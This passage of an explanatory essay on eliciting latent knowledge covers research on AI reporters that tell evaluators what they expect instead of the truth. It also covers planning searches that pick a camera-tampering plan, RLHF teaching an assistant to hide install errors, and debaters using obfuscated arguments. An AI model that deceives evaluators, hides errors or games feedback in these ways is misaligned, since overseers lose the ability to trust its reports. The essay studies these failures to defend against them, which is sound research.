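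An error rate of 0.3% may sound too small to matter. For a rough idea of its weight, imagine that each reporter gives 99% probability to its own answer, and that training weighs the two as an ideal Bayesian would. Each wrong label then multiplies the odds in the simulator's favour by 0.99/0.01 = 99, and thirty of them multiply the odds by

99³⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁰.

For the direct translator to win, an inductive bias for honesty would have to favour it by at least the same factor. A small difference in description length could be enough. Suppose the bias favours simple reporters, and halves its preference with each additional bit needed to describe one. A direct translator whose description was 199 bits shorter would then break even, and 199 bits is about 25 letters of text. Gradient descent does not perform ideal Bayesian inference, and nobody knows how long either description would be. But the calculation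 shows that thirty errors determine which reporter wins only when little else separates the two.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a training method that favours the honest reporter when the data are perfect will still favour it when a few labels are wrong. The stronger the preference, which they call the margin of error, the more labels can be wrong. They therefore focus first on getting that preference and leave label quality for later. They report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, considers data quality more central to the problem. He expects that for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best way to predict the labels will always involve modelling the person who gave them.

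### Keeping the errors out

One of several remedies Christiano and colleagues list is to penalise only answers that are clearly bad. The evaluator compares each answer with an alternative and gives it a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse, and 0 otherwise. This matters most when the answers are sentences. A commenter on *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a post in which Christiano sets out the method of round one, points out that many different sentences can answer a question correctly. A reporter that has to produce the one a person would have chosen needs a good understanding of how people think, which is the ability that makes a human simulator. Training no longer rewards that ability if every correct wording gets a loss of 0.

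Comparisons of this kind are less useful when the answers are probabilities. Even if the diamond stayed in the vault, a forecast that gave it a 10% chance of staying is not unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%, because unlikely things happen. Christiano and colleagues think one can get round this by asking the reporter about particular outcomes drawn from the forecast. A more serious limit is that neither the comparisons nor this fix would help with the thirty wrong labels, because people were confident in those labels and would judge the translator's "gone" unambiguously worse than "safe".

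One suggestion for dealing with confident mistakes is to train an AI critic to point out how a person's answer might be wrong. If the critic raises a doubt that the person cannot settle, she gives no label. This can happen often, as long as enough cases remain in which she is sure. Finding these mistakes should be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will say. If the critic caught 27 of the 30 mistakes, the translator would lose only three marks.

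But a capable critic might be able to make people doubt anything, and it might also keep quiet about the cases that matter most. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the danger of manipulation, and rely on AI systems that are already trustworthy to help train the next ones. The remedy therefore works only to the extent that we already have a critic that speaks up, which is what the training was supposed to produce.

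Another remedy is to make training work with fewer labels. If 10,000 are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. The rate in the example is 30 in 10,000. If training takes a billion labels, the tolerable rate is nearer one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues consider that achievable with realistic care and paranoia, though perhaps too expensive for every label. They also warn that some ways of learning from less data could make the human simulator easier to learn. For example, a reporter that shares parameters with the predictor may learn quickly because it reuses the predictor's knowledge of how people behave.

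The developers would have less checking to do if they could tell which labels needed extra care. Suppose they have some situations where the two reporters would disagree, and have kept these out of training. They could then use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects what a model does in a given case, to look for the labels that push the reporter towards the simulator's answers. They could recheck or discard those labels. In the example, that would mean finding 30 labels among 10,000, which seems manageable if the technique works well enough.

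Even if all these remedies worked perfectly, they would only restore the first column of the table, in which neither reporter makes a mistake. Finding and removing the influential labels helps only if training on the remaining labels produces the honest reporter.

### How planning finds the one bad plan

A reporter that is wrong only about a rare kind of plan is much less safe when another part of the system searches for the plan that the reporter rates most highly.

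Suppose the SmartVault compares 1,000 plans, scoring each by the probability, according to the reporter, that the diamond will still be there at the end. In 999 of them, the vault tries to stop the thieves. The thieves are skilled, so even the best of these plans leaves a 5% chance of a successful robbery in full view of the camera, and none scores above 0.95. The remaining plan corrupts the camera's memory so that the screen keeps showing a diamond while the thieves take the real one.

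| | Best of the 999 protective plans | Corrupting plan | Plan the search selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by the human simulator | 0.95 | 0.999 | the corrupting plan |
| Scored by the direct translator | 0.95 | near 0 | the best protective plan |

If the developers tested the human simulator on plans drawn at random from the thousand, they would find a bad mistake once in 1,000 tries. When the vault uses the same reporter to choose a plan, it makes that mistake every time, because the search always takes the plan with the highest score, and that is the bad plan. This can happen without anything in the system intending to deceive.

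Searching more widely makes things worse. If a fraction p of all possible plans corrupts the camera in this way, the chance that a search through n random plans comes across at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million, a search through 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. A search through ten million plans has a more than 99.99% chance, and it will select the plan if it finds it.

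The result depends on how the scores compare. If one of the protective plans scored 0.9995, the search would choose it and the diamond would be safe. The argument holds only if faking the picture is more certain to succeed than stopping the thieves. That seems likely for a hard task and a camera with an exploitable fault, but much less likely for an easy task where ordinary plans already work almost perfectly.

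### Is honesty the natural thing to learn?

The breaker has shown that a dishonest reporter can fit the labels, but an honest one can too. Training might find the honest reporter without further help, because reading off the predictor's conclusion may be much simpler than building a second model of the world out of human concepts and reasoning in it from scratch.

In his post on the round-one method, Christiano illustrates the hope with an AI that trades shares. It buys a company's stock because it has inferred from talks between executives that the company will announce a merger. The AI already uses this information to trade, so the simplest way for it to answer a question about the company's prospects may be to use the information again. Christiano had talked with machine learning researchers for seven years, and his impression was that many of those who are optimistic about alignment expect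 models to generalise like this once they are capable enough. He adds that many alignment researchers are very sceptical of the whole project.

The exchange between builder and breaker shows that the optimists cannot appeal to the reporter's success on human labels, because the human simulator would have had the same success. They need an argument about inductive bias. But the exchange does not refute them, because it does not establish how likely training is to produce the human simulator. When ARC announced its prizes, it wrote that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

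Christiano gives two reasons to doubt that the bias will favour honesty. Predictable errors in the labels count against the honest reporter, as in the example of the thirty labels. Also, an AI that predicts people as part of its job already has much of what it needs to imitate their answers, but it may have to learn from scratch to translate its own conclusions into ordinary language. A comment on his post adds that this translation could take a lot of extra work if the AI reasons at a different level of abstraction from people. All three concerns apply more to some systems than to others. Training would push a vault AI less strongly towards the human simulator if the AI knew little about people and used roughly human concepts.

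The objection also assumes that a reporter that learns to answer correctly will look for its answers in the predictor. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* accepts that, given perfect labels, "work out the right answer" may well be a simpler lesson than "say what people would say", but argues that a reporter could learn the simpler lesson without using the predictor. If the predictor's state were too hard to read, the reporter could reason from the footage alone. It would then fail on the hard questions because it lacked the ability to answer them, not because it was inclined to please anyone. On this view, the human simulator is one example of a wider class of reporters that reason for themselves, and training has to produce a reporter with the right structure, which matters more than the right goal.

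That argument relies on the claim that a reporter trained only on questions people can answer will not learn on its own to answer much beyond those questions. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives reasons to think it could go further than one might expect. A model that imitates many people can average out their random mistakes, answer each question as a specialist would, and combine what different people know to answer questions that none of them could. It can also learn the tacit knowledge that people use in their judgements but cannot state. A reporter with these advantages would beat any single observer in the vault. But a best-effort human simulator could have the same advantages, because they all draw on what people collectively already know.

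Cunningham's remaining mechanism is that a model may extrapolate from the data better than people do. The optimists need such a model to share what it has learned when asked, but his example suggests that it would not. Suppose a language model trained on astronomical records has found a regularity that no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks it where Venus will be on 16 June, Cunningham argues, we should expect it to answer as an astronomer would and get the position slightly wrong. If it instead has to complete a sentence reporting where observers saw Venus on that date, we should expect it to use the regularity and get the position right. The example is hypothetical, and Cunningham knew of no clear real case.

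The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers another hope, that hidden tampering may resemble visible tampering. A reporter that has learned to report clumsy attempts on the camera might then report subtle ones as well. The breaker replies with a test case in which the two kinds of tampering have nothing in common that a person could recognise. The builder's hope could still hold, because generalisation depends on whether the predictor represents them in similar ways. A painted screen in front of the lens and a fault in the memory chip look nothing alike to an engineer, but a predictor might represent both as cases where the picture no longer depends on what is in the room. If it does, the reporter could learn to look for that.

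ARC suspects that better data alone will not solve the problem, and that training will also have to take account of the reporter's internal structure. Experiments are needed to show whether existing models tend to generalise honestly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests, based on earlier studies of language models, that relevant knowledge is often present in a model before its answers reliably express it. If so, the predictor contains knowledge that an honest reporter could use, as the optimists assume, but a reporter trained only on easy questions might still not use it.

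## Is there a proof that human feedback cannot guarantee honesty?

Friedl and colleagues have proved that human feedback cannot guarantee honesty if training has no preference among systems that do equally well in it. They formalize the argument about human simulators, which shows what assumptions the conclusion needs. One theorem covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training, and another covers evaluators who make none.

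### The weather reporter as a diagram

The proofs use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets, like those in the vault example, with three kinds of variable. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables stand for an agent's choices, and utility variables stand for the reward that training tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses. The diagram includes probabilities for every variable except the decisions, whose probabilities come from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing.

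The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report with three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed) and a question such as "What is the temperature?" In the diagram, arrows run from the measurements and the question to the AI's answer, and from all of these to the reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the right measurement and 0 otherwise. Another variable is whether the sun was shining. It has arrows to the measurements because it affects them, but no instrument records it.

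A variable is observable at a decision if it is a parent of that decision in the diagram, and latent otherwise. Sunshine is latent for the AI, which can at best infer it, and for the developers, who see the same reports. Developers cannot reward an answer for matching something they do not observe, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

A change in the world is an intervention, which replaces the probabilities of some variables and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. If temperatures in training average 10°C, moving the AI to a country where they average 20°C is an intervention. A wind gauge jamming so that it always reads "no wind" is another. If the AI is rewarded for being right about the actual wind and learns that the gauge is jammed, it should stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other two measurements.

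### Capable agents and training strategies

Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every possible intervention. An agent is robustly capable if each of those policies earns the highest possible expected reward under the corresponding intervention. This is a strong idealisation, because such an agent adjusts to any change as though someone had told it exactly what had changed.

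A training strategy has three parts:

- an objective, computed only from variables that the developers observe;
- a procedure for collecting data under the conditions available for training;
- an algorithm that takes an initial agent and the data and produces a trained agent.

A strategy solves ELK if the trained agent is robustly capable and answers every question honestly, including questions about variables the developers do not observe.

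Honesty again means giving one's best guess, so the formal version needs one diagram of how the world works and another of how the agent believes it works. Whether an answer is honest depends on the agent's diagram. Friedl and colleagues assume that both diagrams contain the same variables and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes.

### When rewarding truth is enough

Developers usually cannot read an agent's beliefs, so they cannot reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers to questions they can check. Theorem 4.1 shows that if an agent's observations make it possible to guess a variable correctly, then above some level of capability its best guess is always right. Above that level, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

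The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jon Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's authors. They measured capability by regret, the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. They showed that an agent with low regret under every intervention must have an almost correct causal model of its environment. Roughly, this is because different interventions require different policies, so an agent with a wrong model would lose reward under some of them.

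If the regret is at most δ, the agent's probability for any value of the variable is wrong by at most Cδ, for some constant C. Being in a position to guess correctly means that, in a correct model, the true value has probability 1 given the observations. The agent therefore gives the true value a probability of at least 1 − Cδ and every other value at most Cδ. Once Cδ is below one half, the true value is the agent's best guess. If C were 20, for example, a regret below 0.025 would be enough.

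The condition on the observations is strict. Temperature, rainfall and wind speed are rarely enough to tell whether the sun was shining, so the theorem would not normally cover the paper's own question about sunshine. But according to the appendix, rewarding truth encourages honesty in many more cases, because an agent rewarded for true answers does best by giving its best guess, even if that guess is sometimes wrong.

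Economists have long known how to make honesty the best strategy in particular situations. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for instance, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works because the auctioneer actually hands over the object. But ELK requires an AI that is still honest after training, when people ask it questions and no reward depends on the answers.

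### An engineer with a blind spot

In another of the paper's examples, an AI says whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer evaluates its answers. The AI earns a reward of 1 when its answer agrees with the engineer's verdict and 0 otherwise. Theorem 5.1 concerns an engineer who makes learnable mistakes, which are cases where, given what the AI observes, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

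An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether the AI can learn the mistakes. Suppose one engineer is careless and gives the wrong verdict on 5% of all code, at random. Another is careful but often misses one kind of concealed fault, and passes 80 out of 100 pieces of code that contain it. The AI recognises the fault every time.

| | Careless engineer, any 100 pieces of code | Engineer with a blind spot, 100 pieces with the concealed fault |
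|---|---|---|
| Reward for the AI's honest answers | 95 | 20 |
| Reward for the most likely verdict | 95 | 80 |

The AI cannot predict the careless engineer's slips, so its best guess about that engineer's verdict is the same as its best guess about the code. With the other engineer, it earns four times as much by calling faulty code correct. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Such an agent earns the most reward possible, so it gives the verdict it expects from the engineer. Its model of the world is also accurate, so when it expects the engineer to be wrong, it does not believe the verdict it gives. Friedl and colleagues call this agent an evaluation simulator, a more general name for the human simulator, since the evaluator could also be a machine.

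The word "every" depends heavily on the definition of capability. In the earlier example of thirty wrong labels among 10,000, the direct translator lost 0.3% of the possible reward, and a strong enough bias towards honesty could still have outweighed that loss. Theorem 5.1 excludes the translator because an agent that gives up any reward is not robustly capable. The theorem therefore describes only perfect optimisers. Training that falls slightly short of the maximum reward could still produce an honest agent.

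The last step of the proof also seems to need a stronger assumption than the formal statement makes. An agent must have an accurate model of the world if it performs well under every intervention, but the statement only requires it to perform well under the training conditions. An AI that learned about code entirely from the engineer's verdicts might share her blind spot. It would then believe the faulty code was correct and say so, which is an honest mistake by the paper's definitions.

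### A flawless record in training

Theorem 5.2 shows that a risk remains even if, in response to Theorem 5.1, we train only on code that the engineer judges correctly. Its proof depends on a more general result, Lemma 1.

Lemma 1 is about goals that look the same during training. An environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both under all the training conditions. The goals diverge substantially if, under some other condition, every policy that is best for one does very badly by the other. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly under all conditions will do as well by the right goal in training as any agent could, because the best policies are the same. A training strategy that may produce any agent that performs perfectly in training may therefore produce this one, which will competently do the wrong thing under the condition where the goals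 diverge. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

For the engineer, the argument runs as follows.

1. One possible goal is to say whether the code is correct, and another is to say what the engineer would conclude.
2. The engineer is never wrong about the training code, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. Someone later submits code with a subtle fault that she would miss, and the two goals call for opposite answers.
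4. By Lemma 1, training may have produced the agent that says what she would conclude.

Theorem 5.2 generalizes this. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but makes some under at least one other condition. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

More correct labels of the same kind would not change this result, and neither would a cleverer evaluator, unless she never made mistakes. The conditions in which she makes them could be very rare in ordinary use. But as the example of the thousand plans showed, a system that searches for plans that look good to her can make these mistakes common.

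### How much the word "may" allows

Theorem 5.2 gives no probability that training will produce the simulator. The same reasoning shows that an indifferent strategy may produce the honest agent, which also has a perfect record.

The definition of indifference makes the result weaker still. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, its algorithm may produce either. The theorem is therefore partly about the developers' ignorance. A training procedure could produce an honest agent every time and still count as indifferent if the developers hadn't worked out that it would. Someone who thinks for other reasons that honest generalisation is 99% likely can accept the theorem without changing that estimate.

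The abstract by Friedl and colleagues claims slightly more than Theorem 5.2 establishes. It says that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But a training procedure that responds only to behaviour still has an inductive bias. If the developers knew that this bias reliably favoured honesty, their strategy would not be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply to it.

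The proof thus depends heavily on the premise of indifference, and the only remaining step is to prove that the simulator has a perfect record. That is enough to confirm that perfect scores on questions people can check, however many there are, do not by themselves show that an AI is honest.

The theorems also differ in scope. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 have the same restrictions as Richens and Everitt's result, which covers almost all diagrams with a single decision and a single utility variable, where the decision affects nothing else that matters for the reward. Answering questions about the weather meets these conditions, but running a vault does not, because the vault's actions change what the camera records. Theorem 5.2 does not need these restrictions, because its proof requires only that an agent with the wrong goal and an accurate model could exist.

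### If the AI's model has no diamond in it

The memory fault in the vault example breaks two of the paper's assumptions. One is that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only because she observes too little. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic in a footnote. The vault owners' model is incorrect because it has no arrow from the rhythm of the motors to the contents of the memory. Theorem 5.2 still holds, because its proof uses only the fact that the verdicts are right in training and wrong somewhere else, for whatever reason.

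The more important assumption is that the AI and the developers use the same variables. If the predictor has no variable called "diamond", the definition of an honest answer refers to a probability that does not exist in the predictor's model. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that ELK may be difficult even to define in such cases, and leave them to future work.

For the diamond, the gap looks easy to close if some function of the predictor's variables gives the diamond's location, as the direct translator requires. We can then define the honest answer as the most probable value of that function, and the proof of Theorem 5.2 works as before. The simulator still matches the honest agent wherever people judge correctly, and still differs from it when the memory fault replays old footage. The hardware case remains unproved, but the proof would probably be short. If no such function exists, there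 is no honest answer and the theorem does not apply.

Missing concepts may still make honesty harder to achieve in practice, because translation takes extra work, but the theorems cannot reflect this. They assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world, so they don't account for how much computation a translation requires.

### Feedback on what people can see

Developers also use human feedback to train AI systems to act, and a related theorem covers that case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies widely use for chatbots, people compare two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward function to these choices and train the system to maximise it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when people see only part of the behaviour they are judging.

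In the main example, an AI assistant installs two software packages, and a person judges its work from a log. The assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log has no message about the second package, the person cannot tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If she thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, she prefers a log without an error message, and training teaches the assistant to hide its errors. In simulations, the level of suspicion at which the assistant stopped hiding errors matched the theoretical prediction exactly.

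Lang and colleagues assume that the person forms a belief about what happened and usually prefers the behaviour that is better on average according to that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. With unlimited data, it therefore finds policies that maximise how good the behaviour looks to her. Write J for the real average value of a policy and J_obs for its average value as she estimates it. The difference between them is the average amount by which she overestimates the behaviour minus the average amount by which she underestimates it:

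J_obs − J = overestimation − underestimation.

A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with another policy, if it looks better to the person judging it and she overestimates it more. It shows overjustification if it is actually worse and she underestimates it less. In a second example, the assistant prints a long, tedious log that she would rather not read, only to prove to her that an installation succeeded.

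The theorem compares a policy that looks best but is not with one that is best but does not look best. If the same events always produce the same observations, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the definitions. The first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so its J_obs − J is larger. Its overestimation must therefore be larger, or its underestimation smaller, or both. If its overestimation is larger, it shows deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If its underestimation is smaller, it shows overjustification, because its J is also lower.

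Like Theorem 5.1, this result establishes what must happen, because in both cases the feedback is already misleading during training. In this result, "deceptive" refers only to the person's mistaken estimate and the higher apparent value that comes with it, so it applies equally to a system with no beliefs or intentions.

Developers who know what people can see and what people conclude from it can account for this when fitting the reward function. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated people in four settings where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong action. The corrected method chose the best action in three, but the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback in that setting did not determine the right answer.

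The remaining failure had the same cause. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages, so the person's choices reveal only an average of how much she values the two outcomes. A reward function that strongly rewards suppressing errors fits her choices as well as the correct one does, and no amount of the same feedback would rule it out.

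### Working back from what the evaluator believed

The correction requires a complete description of the person's beliefs about everything that might have happened, which nobody could write down for a realistic task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces this description with beliefs about a limited number of features that people care about. The paper gives the example of a simulated robot hand from 2017 that learned to hover in front of a ball because evaluators watching a video thought it was holding the ball. If the developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have attributed the praise to grasping instead of hovering.

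One of their examples again concerns code. In the simplified version below, the scores are invented, and an evaluator scores code by adding up the value of each feature she believes it has.

| Piece of code | Features it has | Features she believes it has | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | valid, simple | valid, simple | 3 |
| B | valid, security flaw | valid | 2 |
| C | valid, security flaw | valid, security flaw | −3 |

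An AI that takes her score for B at face value learns that this flawed code is worth 2. But if the developers know what she believed, they can infer from B that validity is worth 2, and then from A that simplicity is worth 1 and from C that a security flaw is worth −5. The true value of B is therefore 2 − 5 = −3, so the method has corrected a mistake she never noticed.

The correction depends on C. Without C, the scores contain no information about security flaws, and a reward function that values them at +5 fits the evaluator's scores just as well. Lang and Forré prove more generally that no such ambiguity remains if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator sometimes believes she sees. This requires her to recognise each possible bad feature at least some of the time.

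The vault seems to meet this last requirement. Its owners have no concept of the memory fault, but they have seen empty pedestals and know they dislike them. Their feedback on those cases is enough to establish that a missing diamond is bad, whatever the cause.

The difficulty lies in the table's second column. To correct the score for B, the developers must know that the code has a flaw the evaluator missed. In the vault example, they must know that the diamond is gone. Lang and Forré propose using the internal state of a very capable AI model in place of an explicit list of features. For this to work, the strength of each human feature must be a linear function of that state, meaning a weighted sum of its numbers, though the developers do not need to know the weights. As evidence that such weights might exist, the paper cites work on sparse autoencoders, which translate the internal states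 of language models into features that people can interpret.

Filling in the third column requires a model that represents the code as the evaluator understands it, including her blind spots. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they report no experiments on it. They suggest instructing the capable model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. But they note that language models sometimes represent the truth internally while stating something false. A model that only imitates the evaluator's answers might still represent the flaw in B internally. The method would then treat her score of 2 as approval of code she knew to be flawed, which is the mistake it was meant to correct.

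## Can people learn enough to judge the missing cases?

The best-effort human simulator fails on the memory fault because it reasons only with what people already know. People could therefore try to learn more. An operator who understood the fault could use it to steal the diamond and then label the result "gone". Training would penalise any reporter that still reasoned only with what people knew before and answered "safe".

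Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" loosely to mean everything people do to improve their model of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. If AI systems learn very quickly, ordinary science may not keep up with them. So they imagine AI assistants that automate much of it and teach the results to the operator, ideally until she understands as much about the vault as the predictor does.

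### Assistants that argue

The operator needs grounds to trust what the assistants teach her. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are proposals for training such assistants. Roughly, each trains an AI only on tasks that break down into smaller and smaller pieces, until a person can judge the pieces directly.

In debate, two AI systems take opposite sides of a question and a person's judgement decides the reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system wrote the change, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second replies that one step calls a library that doesn't behave as the first assumes, and after another exchange they disagree only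 about which version of the library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

This works only if a debater who knows that an argument contains a mistake can also find it. In 2020 Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the mistake. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that some claim is false. But as the ranges get narrower, the opponent has to say which one contains a factor, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments also emerged naturally in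 Barnes's experiments.

A dishonest assistant could do the same with the vault. It could split "this plan leaves the diamond on its pedestal" into thousands of claims about motors, wires and chips, one of them false. An honest opponent might know that the diamond will be gone and still be unable to say which claim is wrong.

### Betting against an estimate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose rules under which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, still breaks a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, only assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks one part and bets that its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and at the lowest level human judgement settles the answer. The prover gains only if it bet in the right direction, and its gain is proportional to the estimator's error.

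Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it then splits that part in the same way, the next estimate is off by at most about 0.01, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

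The main theorem uses two numbers to describe an argument. The depth d is how many times the argument breaks down into parts. The number ρ measures how sensitive it is to mistakes in those parts: if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. On nearly every question, an honest prover can expect to earn at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹,

however powerful the estimator is. Against any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average earnings to

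(share of questions answered correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover can therefore earn the honest amount only by being right almost all the time.

The promise to the honest prover has two conditions. It must be able to answer every part of its own argument correctly, and ρ must not be too large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A sixth of all studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, which gives ρ = 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10, because a mistake in any of them is enough to sink it. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence better than long chains of reasoning. (An early version of the paper defined this sensitivity in a way that made the main theorem wrong.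 The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

The estimator needs computation "comparable" to the prover's, but in a theoretical sense that allows very large factors. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest prover's guaranteed earnings are 1/4⁴, or 1/256. To ensure that the prover is right on more than 90% of questions, η must be a fiftieth of that. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², which alone contributes a factor of about 160 million. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each step, so each step can have only a few. The proof gives only an upper limit, and a trained estimator might need far less computation.

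If the prover cannot support "the diamond is safe" with a stable argument, it loses and the owners reject the plan. This is the safer error, though the owners may also reject good plans. Two other restrictions of the theorem matter more for the memory fault. It assumes that people judge the smallest pieces of the argument correctly, so those pieces must be ones a person can judge. It also limits a dishonest prover's reward only on average over some distribution of questions, so it guarantees nothing about the one plan in a million that the vault's search would pick.

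### What an explanation costs

Christiano and colleagues grant that all these difficulties might have solutions. They argue that the breaker can still win even if the assistants are honest and do science as well as their time and computing power allow.

The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, which kept whatever changes improved its forecasts. People learn by considering arguments and doing experiments. These two processes may need different amounts of resources to reach the same knowledge, and which one needs less could depend on the kind of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shape into which a protein folds. Training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could plausibly take much more resources than training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. In that case, the best way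 to understand biology might be to train large networks on biological data, and people might know nothing about these networks except that their predictions are good.

The amount of computation matters because ARC wants a competitive method, one that uses only a little more than training the same system without it. Suppose training the predictor took 100 units of computation, and its owners can use 10 more to teach people. If teaching people something takes 20 times as much computation as gradient descent needs to learn it, teaching them everything the predictor knows would take 2,000 units. Ten units would cover half of one per cent of that. A reporter could then give the best answers this slightly improved human model allows, match every label, and still miss any plan that relies on the rest of what the predictor knows.

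The owner of a single very valuable diamond might pay 2,000 units. But Christiano and colleagues want to remove the economic incentive to deploy AI systems unsafely. An expensive method leaves that incentive in place, because a developer who skips it gets the same capabilities for a fraction of the price. This argument depends on competition, so it weakens if law or agreement makes every developer bear the cost.

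The example also assumes that people need to learn everything, when they may need only the facts the proposed plan depends on. Explaining one rhythm of the motors should take much less work than explaining the whole predictor. That would help with the memory fault, which has a single cause, but less with a plan that depends on thousands of faint regularities at once. The assistants would also have to find out which of the predictor's facts matter for the plan, which could itself take a lot of work.

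Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that explanation takes more resources, but they do not claim to have shown it. They would let the builder win with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but they did not see how the builder would make one.

### Searching for the best change to the human model

If gradient descent finds knowledge so easily, people could use it to improve their own model of the world. This is the idea behind imitative generalisation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes the aim as letting the people who supervise a model learn or access everything it knows, so that they can understand the consequences of what it suggests. The procedure has four steps.

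1. Define a space of possible changes to the human model. One can picture each change as a set of notes that a person reads and believes.
2. Train a model to imitate the forecasts that a person, with AI assistants, would make after reading any given notes.
3. Search for the notes that lead to the best forecasts of the recorded data, with a penalty for notes that people find implausible.
4. Give the winning notes to a person, who then operates the vault and labels the results.

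One way to score a set of notes is to add two terms:

log₂ P(notes) + log₂ P(data | a person who believes the notes),

where P(notes) is how likely people consider the notes before they look at the data.

Suppose that on 20 recorded nights the motors ran in the fatal rhythm, and the vault's wall clock then appeared on the screen to jump back an hour. People with no notes would give each jump a chance of about one in a million, which scores −20. If they read in a note that this rhythm makes the screen show old footage, they might give each jump an even chance, which scores −1. The note therefore gains 19 points a night, or 380 over the 20 nights. People may find the note so strange that they give it only one chance in a billion, which subtracts 30 points, but it still scores 350 points better than no note. The search found the idea directly, so nobody had to think of it or design an experiment.

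In imitative generalisation, people make the forecasts using only the notes, so notes that leave out the memory fault lead to worse forecasts and lose points. A simpler scheme would reward an AI for good predictions accompanied by a believable explanation, but the explanation would not have to match the computation that produced the predictions. The AI could use the memory fault to make its forecast and give a plausible explanation that left it out.

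Notes that contained everything a large predictor knows would be far too long for anyone to read, so the procedure gives people AI assistants. People would also have to judge how plausible the notes are as a whole, which is hard when thousands of claims depend on one another. According to a comment on *notes on learning the prior*, one condition under which the scheme would be safe is that something like ELK already works, so that developers can make the model act only on the part of its knowledge that people can interpret. The scheme might therefore require a solution to the problem it was meant to solve.

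Christiano and colleagues set these difficulties aside too and consider what the search might find. They hope it will add to the human model without changing familiar ideas, so that a person learns how transistors behave and still knows what a diamond is. But the best notes might be billions of numbers that predict every pixel on the screen and contain no entry for "diamond". Or they might use the word with a different meaning, which is worse if nobody notices. The operator could then predict the picture perfectly without knowing how to label it. This is an ontology mismatch, where better predictions no longer lead to better labels.

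### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

Chess gives some evidence of how much people can learn from a system better than they are. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal states. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find concepts with no human counterpart and teach them to people.

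The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's internal states. To find one, they compared the line of play that the program preferred in some position with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction along which the internal state scored at least as high at every move of the preferred line as at the matching move of the worse ones. Other positions that met the same condition served as examples of the concept.

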